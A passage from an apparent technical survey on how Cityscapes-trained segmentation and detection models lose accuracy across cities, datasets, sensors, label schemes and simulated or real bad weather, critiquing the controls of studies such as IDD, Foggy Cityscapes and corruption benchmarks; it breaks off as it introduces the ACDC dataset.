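Fantauzzo and colleagues also tried giving training images the colours and brightness of images from other cars. This did not help ordinary averaging, with one version scoring 42.7% and the other 40.6%. They attribute this to German cities having much the same weather and general look, and differing mainly in what is on the street and how it is arranged. In the terms of *3DLabelProp*, the shift between these cities is more a scene shift than an appearance shift.

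IDDA, a dataset of computer-generated streets, allows place and weather to be changed separately. With images distributed at random over the cars, a model scored 63.6% in familiar settings and 49.7% in an unfamiliar country town, where the road often had no sidewalk. When the weather changed, the score fell from 62.7% to 27.6% in rainy conditions absent from the training images. No model was trained on the new conditions for comparison, so part of each drop may reflect a difference in difficulty. Still, the larger drop for weather is consistent with EuroCity Persons, where a change in light also reduced performance more than a change of place.

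Later work has kept the division by city. *FRIEREN* (2025) uses 144 cars with one city each, while *Federated Black-Box Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) treats each of the 18 training cities as one participant. The 2024 paper reserves 20% of every city's images for testing and also scores each participant on other cities' test images. The official benchmark omits this comparison between familiar and unfamiliar cities. However, the cities have few images for such a test. Darmstadt has 85 finely labelled images, so its test set has only 17, and one more or one fewer tram could noticeably change the result.

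## Cityscapes models tested on other cities and datasets

Researchers who test a Cityscapes model in Rome or Bangalore have to use images that someone else recorded and labelled. Scores fall much further than they did between regions filmed with the same camera, but the city is only one of several differences between the datasets.

### A good result on CamVid and KITTI

Cordts and colleagues included a first test of this kind in their 2016 paper. They took the FCN-8s network they had trained on half-size Cityscapes images, which suited the older datasets better, and ran it without further training on CamVid and on two sets of KITTI images that other groups had labelled. The table compares its average recall, in percent, with the best result previously reported on each set.

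| Test images | FCN-8s trained on Cityscapes | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| CamVid | 72.6 | 62.9 |
| KITTI, one set of labels | 70.9 | 61.6 |
| KITTI, another set of labels | 81.2 | 82.2 |

Recall is the share of a class's true pixels that the model finds, so it does not count false positives. The scores in this table are therefore higher than mIoU figures would be, and they are not directly comparable with the scores in later studies.

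FCN-8s, trained mostly on images from Germany, matched or beat methods that researchers had tuned to Cambridge and Karlsruhe. The result was encouraging, but it doesn't show that location is unimportant, because FCN-8s trained on about five times as many labelled images as CamVid contains.

The networks differed too. SegNet, which held the earlier record on CamVid and on one of the KITTI sets, reached only 57.0% mIoU when trained and tested on Cityscapes, compared with 61.9% for the half-resolution FCN-8s. The comparison is rough because SegNet used fewer training images and a coarser resolution. But much of the Cityscapes-trained model's advantage on CamVid may come from a better network and more data, which made up for the lack of local images. Measuring the effect of changing cities would require training the same network on a similar number of images from Cambridge. The KITTI test didn't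 involve a change of country, since its images also come from Germany.

### Rome, Rio, Tokyo and Taipei

A year later, *No More Discrimination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reported a far less hopeful result. The researchers downloaded Google Street View images from random locations in Rome, Rio de Janeiro, Tokyo and Taipei. Fifteen image-processing experts labelled 100 images per city, using 13 of the Cityscapes classes. The researchers then ran a Cityscapes-trained network on these images without adjusting it.

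They also estimated how well the network could do with local labels. For each city they trained it further on 90 of the labelled images and tested it on the other ten, then repeated this with a different ten until they had tested it on every image once. The table gives the mIoU in percent.

| City | No adjustment | After training on local labels | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt (Cityscapes) | 64.6 | | |
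| Rome | 38.2 | 43.8 | 5.6 |
| Rio de Janeiro | 38.5 | 49.1 | 10.6 |
| Tokyo | 39.2 | 48.3 | 9.1 |
| Taipei | 35.1 | 46.4 | 11.3 |

The unadjusted scores don't fall steadily with distance from Frankfurt, although Chen and colleagues see such a trend. Rome is about 1,000 km from Frankfurt and the other three cities are more than 9,000 km away, yet the network scored slightly higher in Tokyo and Rio than in Rome. It scored lowest in Taipei, which is about as far away as Tokyo. The gains from local training fit the idea better, because they were smallest in Rome, but a single nearby city can't establish a trend.

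Roman streets do not appear to account for the whole drop of 26 points in Rome. If they did, a network trained on them should come close to the Frankfurt score, but it reached only 43.8%, which recovers about a fifth of the loss. In the other three cities, local training recovered between 36% and 41% of the loss.

Local training raised the IoU for motorcycles in Rome from 6.1% to 38.3%, which accounts for 2.5 of the 5.6 points gained overall. The increase seems to reflect a real local difference that a network can learn. Chen and colleagues mention the many scooters in Taipei, where the motorcycle score rose by a similar amount.

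Other classes had strange results. Traffic lights in Rome scored 0.1% before local training and 0.0% after it. Buses fell from 30.4% to 10.6%, although training on images of Rome should not make a network worse at recognising buses there. The small test sets are a likely cause. Ten images may contain one bus or none, and if there is none, a single pixel wrongly labelled as bus gives an IoU of zero for that round. The paper's proposed adaptation method, which uses no labels from Rome, scored 37.5% on buses, so a score above 10.6% was possible. The drop in the bus score explains little of the shortfall, because if it had stayed at 30.4%, the mIoU after local training would still have been only 45.3%.

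The change of camera may also have lowered accuracy. Street View cars carry a panoramic camera on the roof, while the Cityscapes camera was mounted behind the windshield. The Street View images are 1,280 pixels wide and 647 high, well below the Cityscapes resolution, so a distant traffic light covers very few pixels. Local training also adapts the network to the new camera, so the 5.6-point gain does not come only from adapting to Rome.

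The Frankfurt figure is also a slightly uncertain baseline. Frankfurt is in the Cityscapes validation split, so it was probably a new city for the network too. Chen and colleagues don't state whether the Frankfurt score covers the same 13 classes or all 19. If it covers all 19, the true drop is probably larger, because the 13 leave out hard classes such as wall and train.

Anyone running this network on Street View images can expect a loss of about 26 points. The loss would probably be much smaller for a car that drove from Frankfurt to Rome with the same camera.

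### The India Driving Dataset

In *IDD*, Varma, Subramanian and colleagues (2018) kept more of the Cityscapes set-up. Their India Driving Dataset has 10,004 finely labelled images from Bangalore, Hyderabad and the outskirts of both. Like the Cityscapes team, they used a forward-facing camera from a calibrated stereo pair, and their annotators drew layered polygons. The annotators first practised on Cityscapes images until they agreed with more than 95% of the original labels.

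Varma and colleagues trained a DRN-D-38 network on each dataset and compared scores on the 16 classes that the datasets share. The network trained on Cityscapes scored 76% on Cityscapes and 34% on the Indian images, while the one trained on Indian images scored 70% on them. So about 6 points of the 42-point drop remain even for a network trained on Indian images, and that training recovers the other 36. The Indian oracle is much more trustworthy than the one for Rome because it was trained on about 7,000 images instead of 90.

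In the opposite direction, the India-trained network scored 49% on Cityscapes, 27 points below the Cityscapes-trained one. It still transferred better than the Cityscapes-trained network did, perhaps because Indian traffic is more varied, but it also had more than twice as many training images.

The gap affected every class. The Cityscapes-trained network scored 59 points lower than the India-trained one on buses, 49 lower on trucks and 43 lower on people. It also scored 29 points lower on sky. Buses may well look different in Hyderabad, but recognizing sky should require little local knowledge, which suggests that the images differ more generally, such as in light, dust or camera settings. Varma and colleagues do report that Cityscapes models make more mistakes in heavy shadow and at dusk.

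Road edges cause a different problem. Indian roads often have no kerb and end in a strip of mud that a car could drive on if it had to. The Indian dataset has a separate class for such ground. Cityscapes does not, and a network trained on it often labels the mud as road. A planner that relies on this output might steer the car onto unsafe ground.

More recent networks lose less accuracy. De Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, tested a range of Cityscapes-trained models on the Indian images, using only the 19 Cityscapes classes. The table lists four of them under the 2018 result, with mIoU in percent.

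| Network | Classes | Cityscapes | India | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRN-D-38 (2018 test) | 16 | 76 | 34 | 42 |
| ResNet-50 | 19 | 76.4 | 57.5 | 18.9 |
| Segmenter | 19 | 76.2 | 62.0 | 14.2 |
| SegFormer-B5 | 19 | 80.9 | 62.5 | 18.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 19 | 81.6 | 65.7 | 15.9 |

ResNet-50 and Segmenter score almost the same on Cityscapes, but Segmenter scores 4.5 points higher in India. A Cityscapes score alone therefore does not show which of two networks will perform better elsewhere.

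The first two rows are harder to reconcile. DRN-D-38 and ResNet-50 do about equally well on Cityscapes, yet their scores in India differ by more than 20 points. As a result, the drop from Cityscapes to India is more than twice as large in the 2018 study as in the 2023 study. The network design is unlikely to account for that much. The two studies also used different class lists and training recipes, and may have prepared the images differently. De Jorge and colleagues did not train their models on Indian images for comparison, so their drops of 14 to 19 points still include any difference in difficulty between the Indian images and Cityscapes.

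### BDD100K and Mapillary Vistas

Researchers now usually test Cityscapes-trained models on two other datasets, BDD100K and Mapillary Vistas. BDD100K is mainly dashcam footage from the United States. Mapillary Vistas has street photographs from around the world, taken with many kinds of camera, including smartphones.

*BDD100K* (2018), which introduced the American dataset, reports a "dramatic domain shift" from Cityscapes and shows a Cityscapes model failing to recognize an American traffic sign. Scores have risen a lot since then. Bai, Zhuge and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation*, list results for 22 methods that use Cityscapes as their only labelled driving data. The table gives mIoU for a few of them.

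| Method | Type of network | BDD100K | Mapillary Vistas |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBN (2018) | ResNet | 48.6 | 57.0 |
| SAW (2022) | ResNet | 53.0 | 59.8 |
| HGFormer (2023) | Transformer | 53.4 | 66.9 |
| REIN (2024) | Vision foundation model | 63.5 | 74.0 |
| SIFR (2026) | Vision foundation models | 67.6 | 78.5 |

SIFR, the method Bai and colleagues propose, combines two large pretrained networks, CLIP (trained on images with captions) and DINOv2 (trained on images alone). Bai and colleagues leave both unchanged and train only the layers around them on Cityscapes. Without the paper's two new components, the system still scored 65.6% and 76.2%, so most of its lead over the older ResNets comes from the pretrained networks. *Exploiting Domain Properties in Language-Driven Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports a similar 76.7% on Mapillary Vistas with another pretrained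 model.

These systems have had no labels from outside Cityscapes for this task, but their pretraining images cover far more than German streets and very probably include American roads and signs. Their scores show what a developer can achieve today with Cityscapes labels, but are much weaker evidence of how much cities such as Boston and Bremen differ in appearance.

Bai and colleagues give no scores for models trained on the target datasets, so it is unclear how much of the remaining loss better training could remove. The 2018 experiments by Varma and colleagues offer a rough guide. On their 16 shared classes, a network trained and tested on BDD100K scored 60%, compared with 70% for one trained and tested on Mapillary Vistas. They attribute the lower BDD100K score to night scenes, raindrops and reflections from inside the car.

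BDD100K was thus 10 points harder than Mapillary Vistas even for networks trained on it, and SIFR scores 11 points lower on BDD100K than on Mapillary Vistas. The difficulty of the images could explain nearly all of SIFR's gap, so the gap is poor evidence that America is especially unlike Germany. The best Cityscapes-trained model of 2026 scores higher on BDD100K than a network trained on BDD100K did in 2018, though on a slightly different list of classes, so the 2018 score is not an upper limit for newer models.

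### When datasets disagree about labels

BDD100K is convenient because it uses the same 19 classes as Cityscapes. According to *Learning Semantic Segmentation from Multiple Datasets with Label Shifts* (2022), so do the newer KITTI labels and WildDash, a small set of difficult driving scenes. Mapillary Vistas has 65 classes, and the Indian dataset arranges its classes in four levels, from broad to fine. Researchers have to translate these classes into Cityscapes classes before scoring a model.

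How papers match the classes of different datasets has a large effect on the result. *Multi-Target Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation without External Data* (2024) merges the classes of Cityscapes, Mapillary Vistas and the Indian dataset into seven broad groups. Mistaking a bus for a truck then doesn't count as an error, provided both belong to the vehicle group. In results by Varma and colleagues, DRN-D-38, trained and tested on Indian images, scored 66.6% with 26 classes, 72.6% with 16 and 85.9% with seven. One model's mIoU over seven classes therefore can't be compared with another's over 19.

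Datasets can also define classes with the same name differently. *ParisLuco3D* (2023), which presents a lidar dataset from Paris, compares the labels of two other lidar datasets, nuScenes and SemanticKITTI. One labels bike lanes as road and the other as sidewalk, so a model trained on one will be consistently marked wrong on the other's bike lanes, however well it recognizes them. The Paris dataset has labels that follow each set of definitions, so researchers can test models trained on either dataset without merging classes.

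Datasets that define a class identically can still differ in what it contains. *MSeg* (2021), a project to combine many datasets under one set of labels, sorted the "rider" labels in Cityscapes and BDD100K into finer classes. Cyclists made up 85% of the 2,363 riders in Cityscapes and 60% of the 389 in BDD100K, while motorcyclists made up 11% and 31%. A Cityscapes model that does badly on American riders may therefore have been trained on too few motorcyclists. About 6% of the BDD100K riders were mislabeled and weren't riding anything, compared with 1% in Cityscapes. *MSeg* found so many wrong labels for riders, bicycles and motorcycles in the Indian dataset that it corrected those classes separately.

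A score of exactly zero is especially suspect because it can come from an error in matching two datasets' class lists. When Varma and colleagues tested a BDD100K-trained network on Indian images, it scored 0% on sidewalk, wall, fence, traffic sign and traffic light. The network may really have failed on all five, but it would be worth ruling out a matching error before attributing the scores to differences between the streets.

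### Car size, a cause that researchers could isolate

The clearest explanation of why accuracy drops between countries comes from a different task, using lidar to draw three-dimensional boxes around cars. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained the same detector separately on KITTI and on each of four datasets recorded mainly in American cities, then tested each version on all five.

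The measure is average precision, which is high when a detector finds many cars with few false alarms. A detection counts only if the predicted and true boxes have an IoU above 0.7, calculated here from their volumes. On clearly visible cars within 30 metres in Waymo's dataset from Arizona and California, the detector trained on KITTI scored 11.9%, while the one trained on Waymo's data scored 85.3%.

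Wang and colleagues first checked whether the American-trained detectors were missing cars or placing the boxes badly. They tested the detectors on KITTI and gradually lowered the required overlap between predicted and true boxes. Below about 0.4, the American-trained detectors did about as well as the German-trained one, so they were finding the cars but drawing boxes that didn't fit.

The reason was that American cars are bigger. Wang and colleagues point out that the best-selling vehicle in the United States was a Ford pickup more than 5 metres long, while Germany's was a Volkswagen Golf of about 4 metres. A lidar measures a car from one side only, so the detector has to estimate how far the car extends on the other side, based on the cars it was trained on. Small errors in length, width and height compound, so a box in the right place but 12% too small in each direction has an IoU of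 only 0.68 and counts as a miss. Seen from above, where height doesn't matter, its IoU is 0.77 and it passes. This fits the KITTI detector's much higher score of 45.2% on Waymo's data when Wang and colleagues compared the boxes from above.

They then tested the explanation by changing only the sizes. The table gives the average precision on Waymo's data for each version of the KITTI-trained detector, with the Waymo-trained detector for comparison.

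| Version | Average precision (%) |
|---|---|
| No change | 11.9 |
| Average size difference added to each predicted box | 16.2 |
| Further training on KITTI scenes with cars rescaled to the American average | 53.3 |
| Further training on ten labelled Waymo scenes | 70.9 |
| Predicted sizes replaced with the true ones | 77.1 |
| Trained on Waymo data | 85.3 |

Adding the average size difference to the predictions helped little because the detector had already made its boxes slightly larger for the larger cars, so the addition overshot. Rescaling the training cars closed 56% of the gap without any American labels. Giving the detector the true sizes closed 89%, but this overstates what is achievable in practice, since no real detector knows the exact size of every car. On Argoverse, another American dataset, the KITTI detector with true sizes beat the detector trained on Argoverse.

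Car size therefore explains more than half of this loss, and possibly most of it. It explains less on nuScenes, which was recorded in Boston and Singapore with a sparser lidar. Rescaling raised the score there only from 13.3% to 23.9%, and even the locally trained detector reached just 38.1%. Car size also cannot explain the losses in semantic segmentation, where a model labels only what is visible and never has to guess the far side of a car. Wang and colleagues' method can still be applied to these other losses. They identified the kind of error the detector made, picked one possible cause and changed only that.

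### How to read a cross-dataset score

A reader can assess any published drop in performance the same way, by listing what changed between the two sets of images and checking whether the study controlled for each change.

| Possible change | What to check | Control that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Type of camera, position, resolution, image processing | Record the same street with both cameras, or use the target's camera in a source city |
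| Scene | Mix and position of objects, street layout | Test on target images with a similar mix and layout to the source |
| Appearance | Shape and look of familiar objects, light, weather | Keep the sensor and labels fixed and alter one property, as with car size |
| Labelling rules | Class definitions, merged classes, habits of the annotators | Have the target's annotators relabel some source images |

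Sanchez and colleagues isolated the effect of the sensor using PandaSet, an American dataset in which two lidars, one rotating and one fixed, scanned the same scenes at the same time. A network trained on German scans scored 44.2% mIoU on the rotating lidar and 22.2% on the fixed one. Because the scenes were the same, the drop of half came from the change of sensor. A second network scored 32.7% and 21.1%. When they trained and tested it on several consecutive scans merged into one denser cloud, which hides the scanning pattern, its scores rose to 47.8% and 45.0%, and the gap between the lidars nearly closed.

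None of the camera studies is this well controlled. The tests on BDD100K keep the same class list, but the camera, country, weather and time of day all change at once. Tests on Mapillary Vistas also involve a mixture of cameras and require translating its 65 classes into the Cityscapes ones. The Indian dataset comes closest to a test of place alone, because its team used a similar camera and trained its annotators on Cityscapes, though the light and class list still differ.

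An oracle, a model trained on the target data, can't replace these controls because it adapts to the new camera, streets and labelling rules all at once.

The study of Rome, Rio, Tokyo and Taipei had no control set of Street View images from Frankfurt. The same 15 experts could have labelled 100 such images in a total of only 150 hours, at the Cityscapes rate of an hour and a half per image. If the network had scored around 60% on them, most of the drop in Rome would have been due to the city itself. A score around 40% would have suggested that the camera and the labels were mostly responsible.

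## Simulated fog, rain and image damage

Researchers use software to add fog, rain or noise to Cityscapes images and keep the original labels. The street, camera and annotators stay the same, so any loss of accuracy on the altered copies comes from the alteration. Real images don't allow a perfectly controlled comparison, because nobody can photograph the same moment on the same street in both sunshine and fog.

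Results on altered images apply only to that alteration, which may not look much like real weather. The altered images also keep their original labels. If simulated fog hides a pedestrian completely, those pixels still count as "person", and the model loses accuracy for missing someone a human couldn't see either.

### How software adds fog

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, created Foggy Cityscapes with the standard optical model of daytime fog. Fog changes an image in two ways. Its droplets scatter some of an object's light away from the camera, and they scatter daylight from all around towards it. The formula for a foggy pixel has one term for each effect:

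I = R·t + L·(1 − t)

R is the pixel's colour in the clear image, L is the colour of the fog itself (the "atmospheric light"), and I is the result. The transmission t is the share of the object's own light that reaches the camera. Every metre of fog removes the same fraction of the remaining light, so t falls exponentially with distance:

t = exp(−β·ℓ)

Here ℓ is the distance from the camera in metres, and the attenuation coefficient β sets the density of the fog. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which t falls to 5%. Because ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996, visibility equals 2.996/β. Fog is defined as visibility below 1 km, so β must be at least 0.003 per metre.

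At β = 0.02, visibility is about 150 m, and the camera receives exp(−1), or 37%, of the light from a car 50 m away. Suppose the car has a brightness of 40 on a scale from 0 to 255, a wall right behind it has 120, and the fog has 200. In the foggy image, the car has a brightness of 141 and the wall 171, so the difference between them shrinks from 80 to 29. If both were 100 m away, it would shrink to 11.

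The difficult part is finding ℓ for every pixel, because the depth data supplied with Cityscapes contain holes and large errors. Sakaridis and colleagues repair them in five steps:

1. The software converts the supplied stereo data into a raw depth map in metres.
2. It discards depth values where the matching points in the left and right images differ clearly in colour. It then divides the image into about 2,000 small patches of similar colour and fits a flat surface to every patch in which at least 60% of the pixels have valid depth. The other patches borrow the surface of a nearby patch of similar colour.
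3. It converts depth, which runs straight ahead from the camera, into distance along the line of sight.
4. It calculates t from the formula.
5. It smooths t within objects and keeps their edges sharp.

The software takes the fog colour L from a single pixel, ideally one in the sky.

Many Cityscapes images show sunny scenes with sharp shadows and strong contrast. These often look wrong with simulated fog, because real fog scatters the sunlight that would cast such shadows. The software also sometimes takes L from something other than the sky, and a few images show no sky. For their high-quality set, Sakaridis and colleagues therefore kept only overcast scenes in which L came from the sky, which left 550 of the 3,475 training and validation images. They also added fog to the 20,000 coarsely labelled images, without this selection.

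Even the selected images have other weaknesses. The formula assumes equally dense fog everywhere, but real fog drifts in banks. Halder, Lalonde and de Charette (2019) also rendered fog on Cityscapes in *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain*, but varied its density for greater realism. Depth errors that remain after the repair make the fog too thick or too thin in places. Because L is a single colour for the whole image, the method can't simulate a foggy night with street lamps and headlights.

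### The cost of simulated fog, and 101 real photographs

In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues took a Faster R-CNN detector trained on ordinary Cityscapes images and tested it on Foggy Cityscapes at three fog densities. They measured average precision, averaged over required box overlaps from 50% to 95%.

| β (per metre) | Visibility (m) | Average precision (%) | Share of clear score kept (%) |
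|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | | 36.4 | 100 |
| 0.005 | 600 | 30.2 | 83 |
| 0.01 | 300 | 25.1 | 69 |
| 0.02 | 150 | 18.7 | 51 |

The detector lost 17% of its score even with 600 m of visibility, when 78% of the light from an object 50 m away still reaches the camera. Distant objects probably account for much of the loss, since only 37% of the light reaches the camera from 200 m.

To test models in real fog, Sakaridis and colleagues collected Foggy Driving, a set of 101 photographs. They took 51 around Zurich with a phone and found 50 on the web. They labelled 33 finely and 68 coarsely, using the 19 Cityscapes classes. Dilation10, the best baseline of the 2016 Cityscapes paper, scored 34.9% mIoU on the set after training on clear images only. A newer network, RefineNet, scored 44.3%. The photographs also come from other cameras and places, and the set has no clear images from the same sources,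 so these low scores can't be attributed to fog alone.

The photographs are more useful for checking how realistic the simulated fog is, because a network that trains on realistic fog should improve on the real photographs. Dilation10 rose from 34.9% to 37.8% after further training on 498 images from Foggy Cityscapes. RefineNet rose to 46.3%, and to 49.7% when the team added the 20,000 coarsely labelled images, using a network's predictions on the clear versions as labels. Cruder fog, made by filling each hole in the depth map with the nearest valid value, raised Dilation10 only to 36.2%.

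The simulation seems to capture some features of real fog, but the evidence is modest. Sakaridis and colleagues don't report a score for a network trained for equally long on the clear versions of the same images, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

Hahner, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data*, blame imperfect depth for visible artifacts in Foggy Cityscapes. They added fog to computer-rendered street scenes, where every pixel's distance is known exactly. Training on 498 of these images raised RefineNet to 48.6% on Foggy Driving, compared with 46.1% for 498 Foggy Cityscapes images in their rerun. They credit the better fog, but the class scores are a reason for caution. Trucks and buses, both rare in the test set, account for 1.5 of the 2.5 points gained, while the IoU for "person" fell from 59.3% to 55.5%. The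 rendered scenes also show different streets, so fog was not the only difference between the two training sets.

Sakaridis and colleagues ran three dehazing programs on the foggy photographs before passing them to Dilation10, which had been trained on clear-weather images. None of the programs improved its score, which was 34.9% without dehazing and 34.7%, 29.9% and 29.3% with the three programs.

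### Rain

Rain is harder to simulate than fog because every drop near the camera leaves its own streak. Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020), in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, treat near and distant drops separately. Distant drops, each smaller than a pixel, together act like thin fog. The software calculates their transmission as exp(−0.312·r^0.67·d), where r is the rainfall in millimetres per hour and d is the distance in kilometres. At 100 mm per hour, 71% of the light from an object 50 m away reaches the camera, about twice as much as in fog with β = 0.02.

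A physics simulator calculates the path of each near drop relative to the moving car. The software then pastes in a matching streak from a library and colours it with light from the surrounding scene, because a raindrop acts as a small, very wide-angle lens. Finally, it restores the image's average brightness, as a camera's automatic exposure would.

Tremblay and colleagues rendered rain from 5 to 200 mm per hour on Cityscapes and tested six segmentation networks. In strong rain, the networks lost almost 60% of their clear-weather score. ESPNet, which ranked among the top three in clear weather, lost 85% at 200 mm per hour and came last.

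Such losses occur in rare cloudbursts. Halder and colleagues put moderate rain at about 10 mm per hour and heavy rain above 50. They note that rates above 200 usually last only a few minutes outside the tropics.

The choice of images may also have exaggerated the losses. Tremblay and colleagues report using 2,995 Cityscapes images, which matches none of the dataset's splits but is close to the 2,975 in the training set. If they used the training set, the networks had probably been trained on the clear versions of the same images, which would inflate the clear-weather scores.

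The simulation also leaves out wet asphalt, reflections and dark clouds. An image-translation network can learn these from photographs, but it needs rainy examples, and Cityscapes has none. When 67 people rated the realism of images from 0 to 1, the physics-based rain scored 0.44, compared with 0.77 for photographs of real rain.

To compare with real rain, Tremblay and colleagues labelled 25 clear and 25 rainy images from nuScenes, the driving dataset from Boston and Singapore. PSPNet, a network trained on Cityscapes, scored 40.8% on the clear images and 18.7% on the rainy ones, a relative loss of 54%. This is close to the simulated loss, but the causes were different. The real images were dark, and blurred drops on the lens covered parts of the view, but no falling rain was visible. The simulation on Cityscapes reproduces neither the darkness nor the drops on the lens. The sample of 25 images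 per condition is also very small.

### Noise, blur, frost and compression

Fog and rain renderers are designed to be physically realistic. Corruption benchmarks instead use simple filters to simulate many kinds of image damage, and most of these filters don't account for the scene's depth. The two main corruption benchmarks for Cityscapes both adapt ImageNet-C, an image classification benchmark.

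Michaelis and colleagues built Cityscapes-C for object detection. It applies 15 corruptions to the validation images, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (such as snow, frost and fog) and digital changes (such as pixelation and JPEG compression). Developers must not train on any of the 15, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a model handles types of damage that were not in its training data.

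The main score, mean performance under corruption, is the average over all 75 combinations of corruption and severity. Relative performance is that average divided by the score on clean images. On Cityscapes, Faster R-CNN fell from 36.4% average precision to a mean of 12.2%, keeping 33% of its clean score. The same type of detector kept 50% on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and 60% on the simpler PASCAL VOC. Michaelis and colleagues suggest that the drop is larger on Cityscapes because it contains many small objects.

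Changing an image a lot doesn't necessarily hurt detection much. On PASCAL VOC, Michaelis and colleagues found that fog and brightness changes alter the whole image but leave local detail intact, so the detector still performed fairly well. Impulse noise changes only a few pixels but reduced performance drastically. The severity levels of different corruptions are therefore not on a common scale, and the average score across corruptions depends on which ones the benchmark includes.

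Kamann and Rother (2019) did the same for segmentation in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, with 19 corruptions. They divide a model's error (1 − mIoU) by the error of a small reference network, MobileNet-V2, on the same corruption. In simulated fog, their best network, DeepLabv3+ with an Xception-71 backbone, scored 64.1% mIoU and the reference scored 47.4%. The ratio of their errors is 35.9/52.6, or 68%, so the better network's error was about a third lower. A second measure compares how many points each network loses relative to clean images. Xception-71 lost 14.5 points in fog and the reference lost 24.6, a ratio of 59%.

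*Global Average Feature Augmentation for Robust Semantic Segmentation with Transformers* (Rodriguez Salgado, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports results for SegFormer-B5 on 16 of the same corruptions. SegFormer is a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of an image to each other. The table gives mIoU in percent, averaged over the first three severity levels for noise and over all five for the other corruptions.

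| Corruption | Xception-71 | SegFormer-B5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 82.4 |
| Brightness | 68.0 | 81.3 |
| Fog | 64.1 | 78.6 |
| Motion blur | 64.1 | 70.4 |
| JPEG compression | 40.2 | 58.9 |
| Frost | 20.2 | 48.7 |
| Snow | 18.8 | 43.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 14.9 | 60.2 |
| Mean of the 16 corruptions | 43.2 | 66.7 |

Xception-71 kept 55% of its clean score on average and SegFormer-B5 kept 81%, although their clean scores differ by less than 4 points. SegFormer-B5's largest gain over Xception-71 was on noise, but snow and frost each still lowered its score by more than 30 points.

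These gains only partly carry over to other kinds of damage. When Rodriguez Salgado and colleagues tested SegFormer-B5 on a second set of corruptions, chosen to be unlike the first, it kept only 71%. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a benchmark of 76 segmentation models, confirms the advantage of transformers on a dataset of general scenes. It also shows that robustness has improved more slowly than accuracy on clean images.

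Kamann and Rother thought the standard corruptions weren't realistic enough, so they added some of their own. They used an optical design program to calculate the blur of real lenses, which grows towards the edges of the image. This blur lowered Xception-71's score by only about 2 points, to 76.4%, while the standard Gaussian blur lowered it by 18. A model that fails on artificial blur may therefore do well with a real lens.

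### Do simulated scores predict real ones?

Michaelis and colleagues made an early comparison using real images from BDD100K. A detector trained on clear-weather images kept 99% of its score in rain and 85% in snow, and one trained on daytime images kept 72% at night, all far above the 33% that Faster R-CNN kept on Cityscapes-C. However, many of the "rainy" images in BDD100K show only a wet road, which made the rain test easier.

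Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They tested 26 combinations of network design and backbone, ranging from the 2015 U-Net to SegFormer, Mask2Former and InternImage, all trained on Cityscapes. They ran each on the Cityscapes validation images with the 15 standard corruptions, at severity 3 only, and on ACDC, a dataset of real street images taken in fog, rain and snow and at night.

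They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the models' scores on the simulated and real tests. It is 1 if the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

| Simulated condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

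Each model's score on its worst corruption predicted its ACDC score slightly better than its mean score across corruptions did. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that simulated corruptions can reliably stand in for real conditions when comparing models, and that researchers need not collect real images. They make an exception for fog and night, where simulated and real scores are only weakly related.

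A high correlation doesn't measure the size of the loss. If every model lost 10 points in simulated snow and 40 in real snow, the correlation between their scores would be 1. A team choosing among ten networks could use the corruptions to narrow its list, but not to predict how accurate the chosen network will be in a snowstorm.

The correlation may also reflect general quality. Newer and larger networks tend to do better on all images, including clean ones, and that alone would make simulated and real scores rise together. If clean scores correlated at 0.8 with both, controlling for them would lower the correlation from 0.759 to (0.759 − 0.8²)/(1 − 0.8²), or about 0.33. Agnihotri and colleagues don't report how well clean scores predict ACDC scores, so the added value of the corruptions is unknown.

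One of their results counts against this explanation. The brightness corruption barely affects a modern network (SegFormer-B5 lost about 1 point), so a model's score on brightened images is close to its score on clean ones. Yet the brightened-image score correlates at only 0.270 with performance at night, so clean accuracy alone seems to predict night performance poorly, at least among these models.

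The results in the table also suggest that the harshness of a corruption may matter more than its resemblance to the weather. Snow and frost, which do the most damage, have the strongest correlations, and simulated frost predicts performance in real fog better than simulated fog does. Four pairs are too few to establish this, and Agnihotri and colleagues list their use of a single severity level as a limitation. Repeating the test at other severities would help.

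The weak results are uncertain too. If the 26 models were independent, the correlation of 0.349 for fog would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.65, so the true link could be absent or fairly strong. The real uncertainty is greater because the models aren't independent: six are sizes of SegFormer and five are sizes of InternImage.

Some of the corruptions were also poor matches for the real conditions they were paired with. The brightness corruption makes images lighter, so it's an odd substitute for night. None of the 15 corruptions simulates rain, although ACDC contains real rain. The fog corruption ignores how far away things are, so its weak correlation is no evidence against Foggy Cityscapes, whose fog thickens with distance and which Agnihotri and colleagues did not test.

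## Real fog, night, rain and snow

The standard test of Cityscapes models in real bad weather is ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents 4,006 labelled street images from Switzerland: 1,000 in fog, 1,006 at night, 1,000 in rain and 1,000 in snow. The images are labelled with the 19 Cityscapes classes, so researchers can run a Cityscapes model on them without translating or merging labels.

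Earlier collections were small or covered one condition. The ACDC team found that only 1,346 of the 10,000 pixel-labelled images in BDD100K showed any of the four conditions, including 23 in fog, and it considered their labels unreliable.

### Two drives along the same route

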